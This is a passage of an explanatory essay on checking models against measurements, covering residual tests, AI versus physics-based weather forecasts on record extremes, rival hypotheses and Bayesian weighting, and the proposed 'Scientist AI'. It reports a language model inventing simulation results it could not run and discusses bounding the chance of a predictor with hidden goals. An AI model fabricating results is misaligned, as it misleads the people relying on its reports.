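Adding up d² over many readings makes the test more sensitive. For 20 successive readings from one sensor, the total should lie between 9.6 and 34.2 in 95% of cases:

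| Innovations, in standard deviations | Total | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 in size, with no pattern | 20 | Consistent with the model |
| About 1.4 in size | 39 | The model is wrong, or the noise is larger than assumed |
| About 0.5 in size | 5 | The assumed noise is too large |
| About 1 in size, ten positive and then ten negative | 20 | The total is normal, but the errors persist over time |

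No reading in the second row would fail the test on its own. The last row shows why engineers also check whether successive innovations are correlated. If the model is right, earlier innovations should not help predict later ones.

### Comparing the error with a validation uncertainty

The figure of 38 standard deviations counts only the error in measuring the distance. The prediction also depends on the push, which nobody can measure perfectly. ASME's standard V&V 20, written for simulations of fluid flow and heat transfer, combines the sources of uncertainty into one validation uncertainty:

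u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The first term is the numerical error, such as the error from a coarse grid. The second comes from uncertain inputs, and the third from the measured data. This form assumes the three are independent.

For the block, u_num is practically zero because the formula is exact. Suppose the engineer knows the push to within 5%. The distance depends on the square of the push, so its uncertainty is about 10%, or 0.10 m. Then

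u_val = √(0² + 0.10² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.10 m

The error is now between seven and eight times the validation uncertainty instead of 38 times. That is still far too large to explain away, and the engineer can conclude that the model overestimates the distance by roughly 0.56 to 0.96 m, taking two validation uncertainties either side. (The assumed mass counts as part of the model here, because the engineer fixed it at 1 kg and gave it no uncertainty.)

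An error smaller than the validation uncertainty, u_val, doesn't show that the model is accurate. If the engineer knew the push only to within 40%, u_val would be about 0.8 m, and the same 0.76 m error would be smaller than that. The model would be just as wrong, but the experiment would be too imprecise to show it. A report of good agreement should state the validation uncertainty, and a user should check that it is small enough for the intended use.

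### Why tuning can hide a wrong model

An engineer could remove the residual of −0.76 m by raising the friction coefficient from 0.2 to 0.8, which lowers the predicted distance to 0.26 m. This change also removes the residuals for the other two pushes, because in this formula quadrupling the friction coefficient has the same effect on the distance as doubling the mass. More pushes of this kind would therefore only make the engineer more confident in the value of 0.8.

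If the block is really 2 kg and the friction coefficient is still 0.2, the tuned model fails when someone uses it for another purpose. For a block initially moving at 2 m/s, it predicts a slide of 0.26 m, but the block would travel 1.02 m.

In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a way to make room for such errors. In simplified form, they write a measurement under conditions x as

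y(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

where η is the model's output with parameters θ, ε is measurement error, and δ is the discrepancy, the amount by which the model is wrong even with the best parameters. Leaving out δ amounts to assuming that the model is perfect once someone has tuned it, so the parameters absorb errors that have nothing to do with them.

But when δ is included, the data may not determine how to divide the error between δ and θ. A friction coefficient of 0.2 with a discrepancy of −0.76 m fits the middle push exactly as well as a coefficient of 0.8 with no discrepancy. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge, such as a separate measurement of friction or a physical limit on how the discrepancy can vary. Otherwise, a flexible discrepancy term can fit almost any data without showing what is wrong with the model.

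### Residuals as alarms

A large residual can serve as an alarm, telling an operator or a program that a prediction or a sensor has gone wrong. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, built such an alarm for agents that use DreamerV3. This world model makes two estimates of the latent state at every step. One, p(z | h), uses only the history h, and the other, q(z | h, x), also uses the new observation x. Their measure of surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

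surprise = KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)]

Suppose a cup has a 90% chance of being upright based on the history, and the new image lowers that to 10%. The surprise is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.76. If the image leaves the estimate at 90%, the surprise is zero.

In simulated driving and navigation, surprise rose as the researchers added more noise to the sensors. When some readings produced unusually high surprise, the agent looked for a combination of sensors that produced less and ignored the rest. The researchers had trained it with sensors missing at random so that it could cope without them.

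Tests in the driving simulator CARLA corrupted up to five sensors with noise, glare, jitter or delay, always leaving at least one intact. As more sensors failed, the ordinary agent's scores often fell to near zero or below, while the scores of the agent with the alarm declined only slightly in most conditions. Delayed images lowered every agent's scores. The method also gave the most consistent performance in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards.

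For an agent that has only one sensor and can't switch to another, Zollicoffer and colleagues measured how badly the model reconstructed each image, and set an alarm threshold five standard deviations above the average error for normal driving. If an image's error exceeded the threshold, the agent tried to clean up the image. If that failed, it ignored the image and relied on its own prediction until a better image arrived.

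The high threshold limits false alarms. If the reconstruction errors followed a bell curve, a threshold of three standard deviations would produce a false alarm about once in 740 images, or every 74 seconds at ten images a second. A threshold of five would produce one about every four days. However, the high threshold also misses small, persistent errors, which a running total like the one in the innovation test could detect.

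This method also improved videos from Cosmos, Nvidia's video world model, when the researchers corrupted 75% of the input. The average quality score rose from 0.755 to 0.810, but that score measures qualities such as sharpness and smooth motion, not whether the predicted events happen. A simulated emergency gives better evidence of practical value. According to the supplement to *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, an agent facing an unfamiliar event failed every time with no special response, 63% of the time with a prescribed response such as pulling over, and 8% of the time with this method.

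The agent's response to the alarm is weak because it treats high surprise as a sensor fault, when a working sensor also produces surprising readings if the world differs from the model. If the block stops at 0.26 m and the agent rejects the picture, it goes on predicting that the block will slide to 1.02 m. Slowing down or calling for help is safer than ignoring the sensor, because it makes sense whether the sensor or the model is wrong.

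Surprise also compares two of the model's own estimates and has no physical unit. If the encoder collapsed, surprise would stay at zero and never trigger the alarm. Surprise works best as a supplement to residuals measured in metres or degrees.

### Residuals as corrections

Engineers can also train a second model to predict the residual and add its prediction to the first model's output. Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with a system called ReDRAW in *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*. They wanted to train a robot mostly in simulation, where data are easy to collect, and use a little real data to correct the simulator's errors.

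They first trained a world model in the simulator and then froze it. Its latent state is a set of variables that each take one of several values, and it predicts them by giving each value a score û. A small additional network looks at the current latent state and action and produces a correction ê. The corrected probabilities are

softmax(û + ê)

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. If two values have equal scores, each has a probability of 0.5, and a correction of +2 to one score raises that value's probability to 0.88. The researchers trained only the small network, to make the corrected prediction match the latent state that the frozen encoder computed from the next real observation. They then trained the robot's controller inside the corrected model.

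Lanier and colleagues first tested this on four simulated tasks in which they had changed the physics, for example by adding wind or reversing the controls. They used 40,000 steps of data from each changed environment. Retraining the original world model on these data helped at first in some cases, but it eventually overfitted in all of them. ReDRAW kept performing well through 3 million training updates. This matters for real robots because developers can't keep testing on the robot to find out when to stop training.

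The researchers also tested ReDRAW on a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot that follows a lane using a camera. About 17 minutes of human driving supplied the real data. The controller from the simulator got round the track without correction but strayed far from the centre of the lane. The correction kept it close to the centre. When the researchers reversed the robot's controls, ReDRAW was the only method they tested that completed laps. A motion tracker measured the robot's actual position, so the result does not depend on the model's latent error.

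With 10,000 steps of data instead of 40,000, ReDRAW could overfit, most clearly in a task of catching a ball in a cup. It also needed varied experience from the simulator, and real data from random actions were only occasionally enough. Lanier and colleagues suspect that small amounts of data are enough only for conceptually simple changes in the physics. The method also assumes that the observations contain everything needed to predict what comes next, so the researchers supplied the robot's velocity along with the image.

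A learned correction can improve predictions while hiding the cause of the original error. In the reversed-controls test, the researchers knew the cause because they had created it. If a technician had swapped two wires by accident, ReDRAW might have compensated equally well, leaving the fault undetected. The corrected model would then make wrong predictions once someone repaired the wiring.

A learned correction can also fail outside the data it learned from. Suppose the engineer pushes the block only at 2 N·s and learns to subtract 0.76 m from every prediction. For a push of 1 N·s, the original model predicts 0.26 m and the corrected one predicts −0.50 m, which would mean the block slid backwards. Such problems are easier to spot if the engineer keeps the original model and records its residuals alongside those of the corrected model, because a correction that grows from week to week is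 a sign that something has changed.

### Weather forecasts and their daily check

Weather forecasters compare predictions with reality on a scale few other fields match. A forecasting centre predicts conditions a few hours ahead, then compares the forecast with incoming readings from ground stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites. It uses the differences to correct its estimate of the atmosphere, and the next forecast starts from that corrected estimate. This process, called data assimilation, is similar in principle to the Kalman filter. The differences also help to find bad instruments. If a station reads 2 °C above the forecast for weeks while nearby stations match the forecast, its thermometer is probably faulty.

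The corrected estimate on a regular grid is called an analysis. A reanalysis applies a single system to decades of old observations. The best known is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and many learned weather models train on it. Most of these models also start their forecasts from an analysis, so they still rely on a physics-based system to estimate the current weather.

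The learned models now often beat the physics-based ones on average. Their performance outside their training data is harder to establish, and the titles of two 2026 studies seem to contradict each other on it.

### Records outside the training data

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three learned models that each forecast a single value (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. The comparison used weather from 2020 that broke the local record for that calendar month in the training data, which covered 1979 to 2017. Counting each grid cell separately, the 2020 data contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

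Over all days in 2020, most of the learned models predicted temperature better than HRES, and all of them predicted wind better. But on record-breaking values, HRES had smaller errors than every learned model at nearly all lead times. A test on 2018 data showed the same pattern.

The learned models underestimated both the heat of hot records and the cold of cold ones, and these residuals grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues say that the models behave as if they had a soft cap on local values. HRES had a much weaker tendency to do this. The learned models also tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they share training data, so agreement among them would not have ruled out a shared error.

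In a 2026 press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, says that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. The release also mentions remedies, including adding simulated extremes to the training data and combining learned models with physics.

### Judging a forecast only on extreme days

A statistical objection to this comparison is that an unbiased forecast can look far too low when it is checked only on record days. Suppose the best information available gives a 30% chance of 42 °C tomorrow and a 70% chance of 36 °C. Developers usually train single-value models to minimize squared error, which makes the best forecast the average, 37.8 °C. If the local record is 40 °C, this forecast never predicts a record. The residual is +4.2 °C on days when the record falls and −1.8 °C on the others, and over many such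 days these average to zero.

By the same standard, someone who predicted 42 °C every day would look perfect. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. A single run of a physics-based model has an advantage on record days because it follows one possible future, which sometimes reaches 42 °C, rather than averaging over many.

To address this problem, Zhang and colleagues ran a second test on cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the record. HRES still did better. The gap was largest at short lead times, which averaging doesn't readily explain, because the possible outcomes differ least when the forecast is only a day or so ahead. But in the main comparison they scored HRES against analyses from its own system, which may have helped it most at short range.

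A fairer test compares probabilities. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the residual to forecasts that give a range of outcomes:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and y is the observation. If a forecast gives 38 °C and 40 °C equal chances and the temperature reaches 41 °C, the score is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 °C. Lower scores are better, and for a single-value forecast the score is the size of the residual. To concentrate on heat above 39 °C, a tester raises all lower values to 39 °C before computing the score. Correct forecasts of cool days then score zero, but false alarms still raise the score.

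In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) applied this score to 2020 forecasts from the same three learned models and HRES. They first converted each model's single-value forecasts into probabilities, based on what had happened when that model gave similar forecasts. GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, even at thresholds that marked new records.

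This result is compatible with the one in favour of HRES. Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion on the same data they used for the test. If a model always predicts 38 °C when the actual temperature will be 42 °C, the conversion maps 38 to 42 and the error disappears. Their score therefore measures how useful a forecast could be after an ideal correction, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured the forecast as issued. GraphCast's uncorrected temperature forecast for a record-hot day is still likely to be too low.

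### Learned models that forecast a range

Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of possible outcomes, as weather centres have long done with physics-based models. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's 50-member ensemble. They used land temperatures from 2022 and again defined heat records relative to the years 1979 to 2017. They also included the ECMWF ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since weather services seldom publish the raw output.

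The second column below shows how much the Brier score improves on the raw ensemble's for forecasts three days ahead. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The third column gives the range of improvement over lead times from 12 hours to five days.

| Forecast | Improvement on heat records | Records hotter than every ensemble member |
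|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | – | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the learned models, partly because it predicted too many. For every 100 records its probabilities implied, 72 occurred, compared with 148 for the raw ensemble and about 97 for WeatherNext 2.

On this evidence, it is wrong to say that learned models in general forecast record heat worse than physics-based ones. Wessel and colleagues attribute much of the earlier deficit to comparing an average with a single run of a physics-based model, although they don't rule out that learned models have trouble beyond their training data. Their study covers one year and one variable, so it can't show how the learned ensembles would do on tropical cyclones or extreme rain. ECMWF has also since increased the resolution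 of its ensemble.

### When the reference data disagree

Both studies mostly compared forecasts with analyses, which are partly model output. Wessel and colleagues checked how much this matters by using two references, ERA5 and the starting state of HRES. They counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES data, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

The ranking depended on which dataset the forecasts were scored against. The learned models clearly beat the ECMWF ensemble when scored against the HRES data. They lost most of that advantage against ERA5, where the ECMWF ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The learned models had been trained on HRES data, and they reproduced details of mountain temperatures that ERA5 smooths out. An older learned model trained on ERA5, which the researchers tested on 2020, beat the ECMWF ensemble against ERA5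 but came last against the HRES data.

The study therefore compared the forecasts with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, its closest measure of the residual against reality. WeatherNext 2 improved on the ECMWF ensemble's Brier score for records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days, and WeatherGen improved on it by 7% and 16%. About half of the record temperatures at the stations were still hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF. The station readings are not fully independent, because both references had already incorporated them, but neither learned model was trained directly on them.

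### How a residual can mislead

A faulty sensor can produce a large residual from a good model, or a small one from a bad model if the sensor's error cancels the model's. The engineer with the block can guard against this by measuring the distance with a second tape or checking the camera against marks at known positions. Comparing two sensors works only if they don't share a fault. For example, two thermometers in the same patch of sunlight will both read too high, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

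Testing a model on the data used to fit it makes the residuals too small. The pushes used to estimate the friction coefficient as 0.8, for example, can't also confirm it. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) avoids this problem by starting its tests of GraphCast in January 2022, since the operational version had been fine-tuned on data through 2021. Tests on record-breaking days need the same care, because a day that beats the 1979–2017 record may not be outside the training data if the model was also trained on later years.

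Inflated noise estimates can make any model pass. If the engineer claims an uncertainty of 0.5 m instead of 0.02 m, the block's residual shrinks from 38 standard deviations to 1.5. A learned model that estimates its own uncertainty can also pass by giving very wide ranges. A tester should check both how often measurements fall inside the stated ranges and how wide the ranges are. If 99 out of 100 measurements fall inside ranges that should contain 90, the ranges are too wide.

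Small residuals under narrow conditions are weak evidence of accuracy under other conditions. In a May 2026 talk, Zhang and colleagues noted that learned models in earlier studies predicted cyclone tracks better than HRES, but predicted cyclone intensity worse than operational physics-based forecasts. The learned models also forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well, but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

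## Keep rival explanations open until a test separates them

A large residual shows that something is wrong with a prediction or a measurement, but not what. Suppose the engineer gives the wooden block a push of 2 N·s on a patch of table that no film has covered. For a 1 kg block and a friction coefficient of 0.2, the predicted distance is 1.02 m, but the block stops after 0.26 m. Perhaps the block weighs 2 kg, or perhaps it weighs 1 kg and the new patch is rough, with a friction coefficient of 0.8.

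Both explanations fit exactly, and harder or softer pushes on the same patch would not separate them. As in the tuning example, the distance depends on the mass m and the friction coefficient μ only through m²μ, which is 0.8 in both cases. An engineer who chose one of them now would be guessing. It is better to treat both as held-open hypotheses, meaning explanations that stay in play, each with a stated weight, because no test has yet separated them. (The label is descriptive, not a standard term.)

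Philosophers call the general problem underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that a hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with other assumptions. A failed prediction therefore shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. The same evidence may also support several theories equally well, including theories nobody has thought of.

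Similar errors in predicted orbits can have different causes, as astronomers found with Uranus and Mercury. An unseen planet, Neptune, explained the errors for Uranus. When Mercury's orbit also departed from the calculations, astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. The fault was in Newton's theory, and nobody had a satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

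### From one favourite to a family

In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the geologist Thomas Chamberlin wrote that people who have only one explanation grow fond of it, as a parent does of a child, and begin to notice the facts that fit and neglect the ones that don't. A tentative theory can then become what he called a ruling theory without passing any further test. His remedy was to develop every reasonable explanation from the start.

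Several of the rival explanations may be right at once. In Chamberlin's day, geologists disagreed about whether rivers, glaciers or a sinking crust had made the basins of the Great Lakes. He thought all three had, and that the real problem was to find out how much each had contributed. The block could be a mixed case too, since a mass of 1.5 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.355 also give 0.26 m.

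The biophysicist John Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, turned this attitude into a procedure:

1. Devise alternative hypotheses.
2. Devise an experiment whose possible outcomes will each exclude at least one of them, as nearly as possible.
3. Carry it out so as to get a clean result.
4. Divide what remains into finer hypotheses and repeat.

Platt credited this routine with the rapid progress of molecular biology. For example, after Watson and Crick proposed the double helix in 1953, biologists could ask whether its two strands stay together or separate when a cell divides. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl labelled DNA with isotopes of different density and found that the strands separate.

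*Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?* reports that critics severely attacked Platt for idealizing certain fields and for faults in his history. Clean exclusions are also rare where measurements are noisy. A result may make one explanation ten times less likely than another without ruling it out, and adjusting the weight given to each explanation is then more accurate than eliminating one. Statisticians do something similar when they compare several models on the same data instead of testing one default hypothesis. In *Revisiting Chamberlin*, Elliott and Brook (2007) consider Chamberlin's method particularly relevant to the debate between those two approaches.

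### Timing the slide

The heavy block and the rough patch differ in how long the slide lasts. After a push p, the stopping time is

t = p / (mμg)

which depends on mμ instead of m²μ. It comes to 0.51 s for the heavy block and 0.26 s for the block on the rough patch, so time is the thing to measure.

Before timing it, the engineer gives each explanation a weight of 0.45 and keeps 0.10 for "neither". The timer reads 0.50 s, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.05 s. By Bayes' rule, each new weight is proportional to the old weight multiplied by the probability density of this reading under that explanation. For the two named explanations, the density is a bell curve centred on the predicted time. "Neither" predicts no particular time, so the engineer assumes that any time from 0 to 2 s is equally likely, which gives a density of 0.5 per second.

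| Explanation | Old weight | Density at 0.50 s | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy block | 0.45 | 7.82 | 3.52 | 0.986 |
| Rough patch | 0.45 | 0.00008 | 0.00004 | 0.00001 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.014 |

The result depends on the density assumed for "neither". If the engineer had assumed a time between 0.2 and 0.7 s, the density would have been 2 per second and "neither" would have ended with a weight of 0.05. But the heavy block would still be about 100,000 times as probable as the rough patch, because that comparison doesn't involve "neither".

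Suppose the timer had read 0.80 s. The heavy-block prediction would be off by nearly six standard deviations and the rough-patch prediction by nearly eleven, so "neither" would get more than 0.9999 of the weight. Bayes' rule divides the weight only among the explanations listed, so if the engineer had left out "neither", the heavy-block explanation would have become practically certain just because its prediction was less wrong.

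### Explanations that nobody listed

The reading of 0.50 s does not prove that the block weighs 2 kg. Suppose the instrument that records the push reads twice too high, and the real push was 1 N·s. A 1 kg block with a friction coefficient of 0.2 would then set off at 1 m/s, exactly as the heavy block does, and a film of one would match a film of the other. Other measurements can tell them apart:

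| Explanation | Distance | Time | Weight on a scale | Force to drag it steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy block | 0.26 m | 0.51 s | 19.6 N | 3.9 N |
| Rough patch | 0.26 m | 0.26 s | 9.8 N | 7.8 N |
| Faulty push reading | 0.26 m | 0.51 s | 9.8 N | 2.0 N |

If the engineer had listed the faulty reading separately, with a weight of 0.05 taken from "neither", the timing would have raised that weight to 0.10 and left the heavy block with 0.89. The faulty reading predicts 0.51 s precisely, but as part of "neither" it was given a probability density spread over two seconds. A catch-all entry can therefore give too little weight to a specific rival that nobody has thought of.

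John Stuart Mill made a stronger version of this point in the 19th century. He wrote that two conflicting hypotheses may both account for the known facts, while perhaps a thousand others are equally possible but beyond our power to imagine. The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argues that scientists are unlikely to think of all the plausible alternatives to the theories they accept. Philosophers call this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, replies that Stanford has not given evidence that such alternatives to today's theories are likely. Philip Kitcher, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider" whether it is a serious threat.

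Kitcher's policy is reasonable for a theory that has survived a century of tests, but riskier for a model trained last month whose failures nobody has studied. A tester can estimate the probability that neither explanation is right by counting how often the cause of a past fault was missing from the original list. If it was missing in 3 of the last 20 investigations, 0.15 is a sensible starting estimate.

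### Choosing the next measurement

Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 that experimenters should choose the experiment from which they expect to learn most. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give the formula for this expected information gain:

EIG(ξ) = H[p(θ)] − E{H[p(θ | ξ, y)]}

Here ξ is an experiment, y is its outcome and θ is the true hypothesis. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ p log₂ p in bits. The formula subtracts the uncertainty expected after the experiment from the uncertainty before it.

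If the three explanations in the last table are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. With nearly perfect instruments, measuring the distance again provides no information. Timing the slide or weighing the block provides 0.92 bits, because each separates one explanation from the other two. Dragging the block with a spring balance separates all three and provides the full 1.58 bits, so it is the best choice.

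How much a test reveals also depends on the precision of the measurement. If only the heavy block and the rough patch remain as explanations, and they are equally likely, a timer with an error of 0.05 s provides about 0.98 of the 1 bit of information available. A hand-held stopwatch with an error of 0.25 s provides only about 0.16 bits.

The calculation can take a lot of computation because it covers every possible outcome of every experiment under every hypothesis. It also depends on the current list of hypotheses and their weights. Measuring the distance again scores zero because all three explanations predict 0.26 m, yet measuring with a second tape might show that the engineer misread the first. A tester should therefore spend part of the budget on checks that score zero under the listed hypotheses, such as repeating a measurement with a different instrument.

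*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) describes an agent that generates its own list of hypotheses while playing a version of Zendo, a game in which players try to work out a secret rule about arrangements of pieces. From one example that obeys the rule, a language model proposes five possible rules in each of seven families, such as colour, shape and touching. The agent turns each rule into a short program and runs it on new scenes to see what the rule predicts. It then tests the scene with the highest expected information gain and reweights the rules. This method makes it easier to list many hypotheses, but not to know when the list is complete. The initial seven families don't include the number of pieces, for instance, so the first list could easily omit a rule such as "exactly four pieces".

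Language models can also keep track of how probable each rival explanation is, if they have time and tools to calculate. Filbry and colleagues tested this with a game of twenty questions and with invented worlds in which the model had to identify a protein from experiments. With reasoning switched off, every model's final probability for the right answer averaged over 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian calculation that chose its own experiments. With reasoning on, the best model matched the exact calculation in the simpler protein worlds. In the harder ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but made up the results when it had no way to run one. When it could run code, it did about as well as the exact calculation.

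The probabilities a chatbot gives to rival explanations may not be consistent from one conversation to the next. When Filbry and colleagues asked for related probabilities in separate chats, the answers usually broke basic rules of probability. The two stronger models rarely made such errors within a single chat. The researchers recommend keeping an explicit record of the current beliefs, which people can also inspect.

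### Running several models at once

Engineers who track moving objects have a method for keeping hypotheses open while readings arrive. In multiple-model estimation, which D. T. Magill proposed in 1965, a separate Kalman filter runs for each hypothesis. After every reading y, the weight wᵢ of model i becomes

wᵢ p(y | model i) / Σⱼ wⱼ p(y | model j)

Suppose one filter assumes a heavy block and another assumes a rough patch, and both start with equal weights. A tenth of a second after the push, they predict positions of 0.09 m and 0.16 m, respectively. If the expected variance is 0.0013 m² and the camera measures 0.09 m, the heavy-block filter's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.87. The filters can therefore start to separate the explanations before the block has stopped.

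Each hypothesis needs its own filter, so covering every combination of ten masses, ten friction coefficients and ten errors in the push would take 1,000 filters. If the right hypothesis can change from one reading to the next, even two hypotheses give over a million possible histories after 20 readings. The interacting multiple model filter, which Henk Blom and Yaakov Bar-Shalom published in 1988, avoids tracking every history by blending the filters' estimates at each step.

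A model's weight can also fall too low to recover quickly. Suppose many readings on a smooth part of the table have reduced the rough-patch model's weight to 10⁻¹², and the block then slides onto a rough part. If each new reading favours roughness by a factor of ten, the weights take twelve readings to become level. At ten readings a second, the block will have stopped by then. Engineers can prevent this by giving every model a small minimum weight. With a minimum of 0.001, three readings are enough. A minimum weight does not help when all the models are wrong, so engineers still have to check whether the leading filter's residuals are the expected size.

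Ensembles apply a similar idea to neural networks. Developers train several networks with different random starting values, and sometimes on different samples of the data. Where the networks' predictions differ, the data probably did not determine the answer, and a planner can slow down or request a measurement. Five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one.

Networks trained on the same data share its gaps. If every film shows the same table, all five networks may make the same wrong prediction for ice despite their different starting values, so their agreement doesn't show that the prediction is right. The ensemble also needs a physics-based model, or some networks with other training data or other built-in assumptions, such as a friction coefficient that can vary.

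Averaging an ensemble's outputs can also hide disagreement between its networks. If half the networks predict a slide of 1.02 m and half predict 0.26 m, the average is 0.64 m, which none of them predicted.

### A distribution over theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose to build an entire AI system around rival explanations. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world instead of pursuing goals in it. One part, the world model, would generate theories and weight them by the evidence. Another, the inference machine, would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions. The weight of a theory T after data D would follow Bayes' rule:

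P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

The prior P(T) falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write down the theory T. If it halves with each extra bit, a theory that is 10 bits longer than its rival has 1/1,024 of the rival's prior probability, and overtakes it only if the data favour the longer theory by a factor of more than 1,024.

The main reason to average over theories is caution. Suppose one theory has a weight of 0.55 and gives an action a 2% chance of causing harm, while another has a weight of 0.45 and gives it a 60% chance. A system that uses only the leading theory reports 2%, while the weighted average is 0.55 × 0.02 + 0.45 × 0.60, or about 28%. A safety check with a 5% limit would allow the action based on the first figure and block it based on the second. Ordinary training often leads a network to settle on one of several explanations that fit equally well, and the choice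 may be arbitrary.

Nobody can enumerate every theory, so neural networks would have to approximate both the weights and the averages. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried the relevant methods only on specialized theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate. They also left open which language the theories should use. That choice would change the prior, because a theory that is short in one language may be long in another.

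*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements about the world. Its training data separate facts, such as direct measurements and proofs, from records of what people said. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a claim that global temperatures will rise by at least 1.5 °C by 2035. The data would record who made the claim and in what context, and the predictor would have to infer from the evidence whether it was true.

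The 2026 paper also gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training loss, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. It also argues that R is small, but it measures neither for a real system, and it gives only a set of requirements for sorting data into facts and claims.

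The bound concerns hidden goals, not errors in the posterior, which Bengio and colleagues say can be wrong if there are too few data, the prior is bad or the range of theories leaves out the truth. Bengio's earlier post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, assumes that the set of theories includes the correct one, or at least the best that a human could conceive by combining existing ideas. Unconceived alternatives are a problem here because, if every listed theory gives an action a 1% chance of causing harm, the average is also 1%, whatever the real danger.

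The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that if it did succeed, it would have the same kind of alignment failures as AI agents. One commenter objects that a system that never interacts with its environment only indexes knowledge and isn't a scientist.

The commenter is right that some questions need an experiment. A Scientist AI with a million records of how far the block slid could not tell whether a heavy block or a rough patch explained the distance. But it could work out that someone should time the slide, and the 2025 proposal includes designing experiments. People would run the experiments, and under the 2026 scheme the results could become training data in a later round. The system could therefore learn from interventions, though more slowly than one that acts for itself.

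### Closing and reopening a hypothesis

Testing every explanation forever would be too expensive, so a tester needs a rule for stopping. It is reasonable to close a hypothesis when all of these conditions hold:

- Its prediction, written down beforehand, differed from a rival's by several times the measurement error.
- The measurement contradicted it by a margin fixed in advance, such as four standard deviations.
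- A second measurement, with different instruments, also contradicted it.
- At least one remaining explanation fits the results in its own right, for instance to within two standard deviations.

The rough-patch explanation meets every condition except the third. The time it predicts is 4.8 standard deviations from the measured time, while the heavy-block explanation's prediction is almost exactly right. Before ruling out the rough patch, the engineer should drag the block across it with a spring balance, which doesn't depend on the timer. A force near 3.9 N would rule out the rough patch and also count against a faulty push reading.

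Closing a hypothesis means nobody spends more time on it, but the engineer should still record its prediction and the measurement that contradicted it. Suppose the engineer later discovers that the timer started 0.24 s early and the slide lasted 0.26 s, which exactly matches the prediction for a rough patch. The engineer should then return to the original weight of 0.45 and recalculate with the corrected reading, because the weight of 0.00001 came from the faulty reading.

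Other good reasons to reopen the list are a drift in the surviving explanation's residuals, a new rival that fits equally well, and a move to untested conditions. For example, if the engineer replaces the table, evidence about the old patch is of little use for predicting friction on the new table. A single odd reading is a reason to repeat the measurement before changing anything else.

### Acting while several remain

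People often have to act before they can separate the explanations. Suppose a machine is about to send the block across the patch at 2 m/s, and the edge of the table is 0.8 m away. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, the block slides 1.02 m and falls off. With 0.8, it stops after 0.26 m. If each explanation has a weight of 0.5, the block has a 50% chance of falling. Using the average coefficient, 0.5, would hide this risk because it gives a slide of only 0.41 m. The engineer should calculate the outcome under each explanation before averaging the losses.

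Say that a fall costs $100, running the machine at a slower 1.5 m/s costs $5 in lost time, and a test that reveals the friction costs $1. At the slower speed, the block stops within 0.57 m under either explanation. If P is the weight of the lower friction, the expected costs are:

| Action | Expected cost | With P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Run at full speed | $100 × P | $50 |
| Run slowly | $5 | $5 |
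| Test, then choose the speed | $1 + $5 × P | $3.50 |
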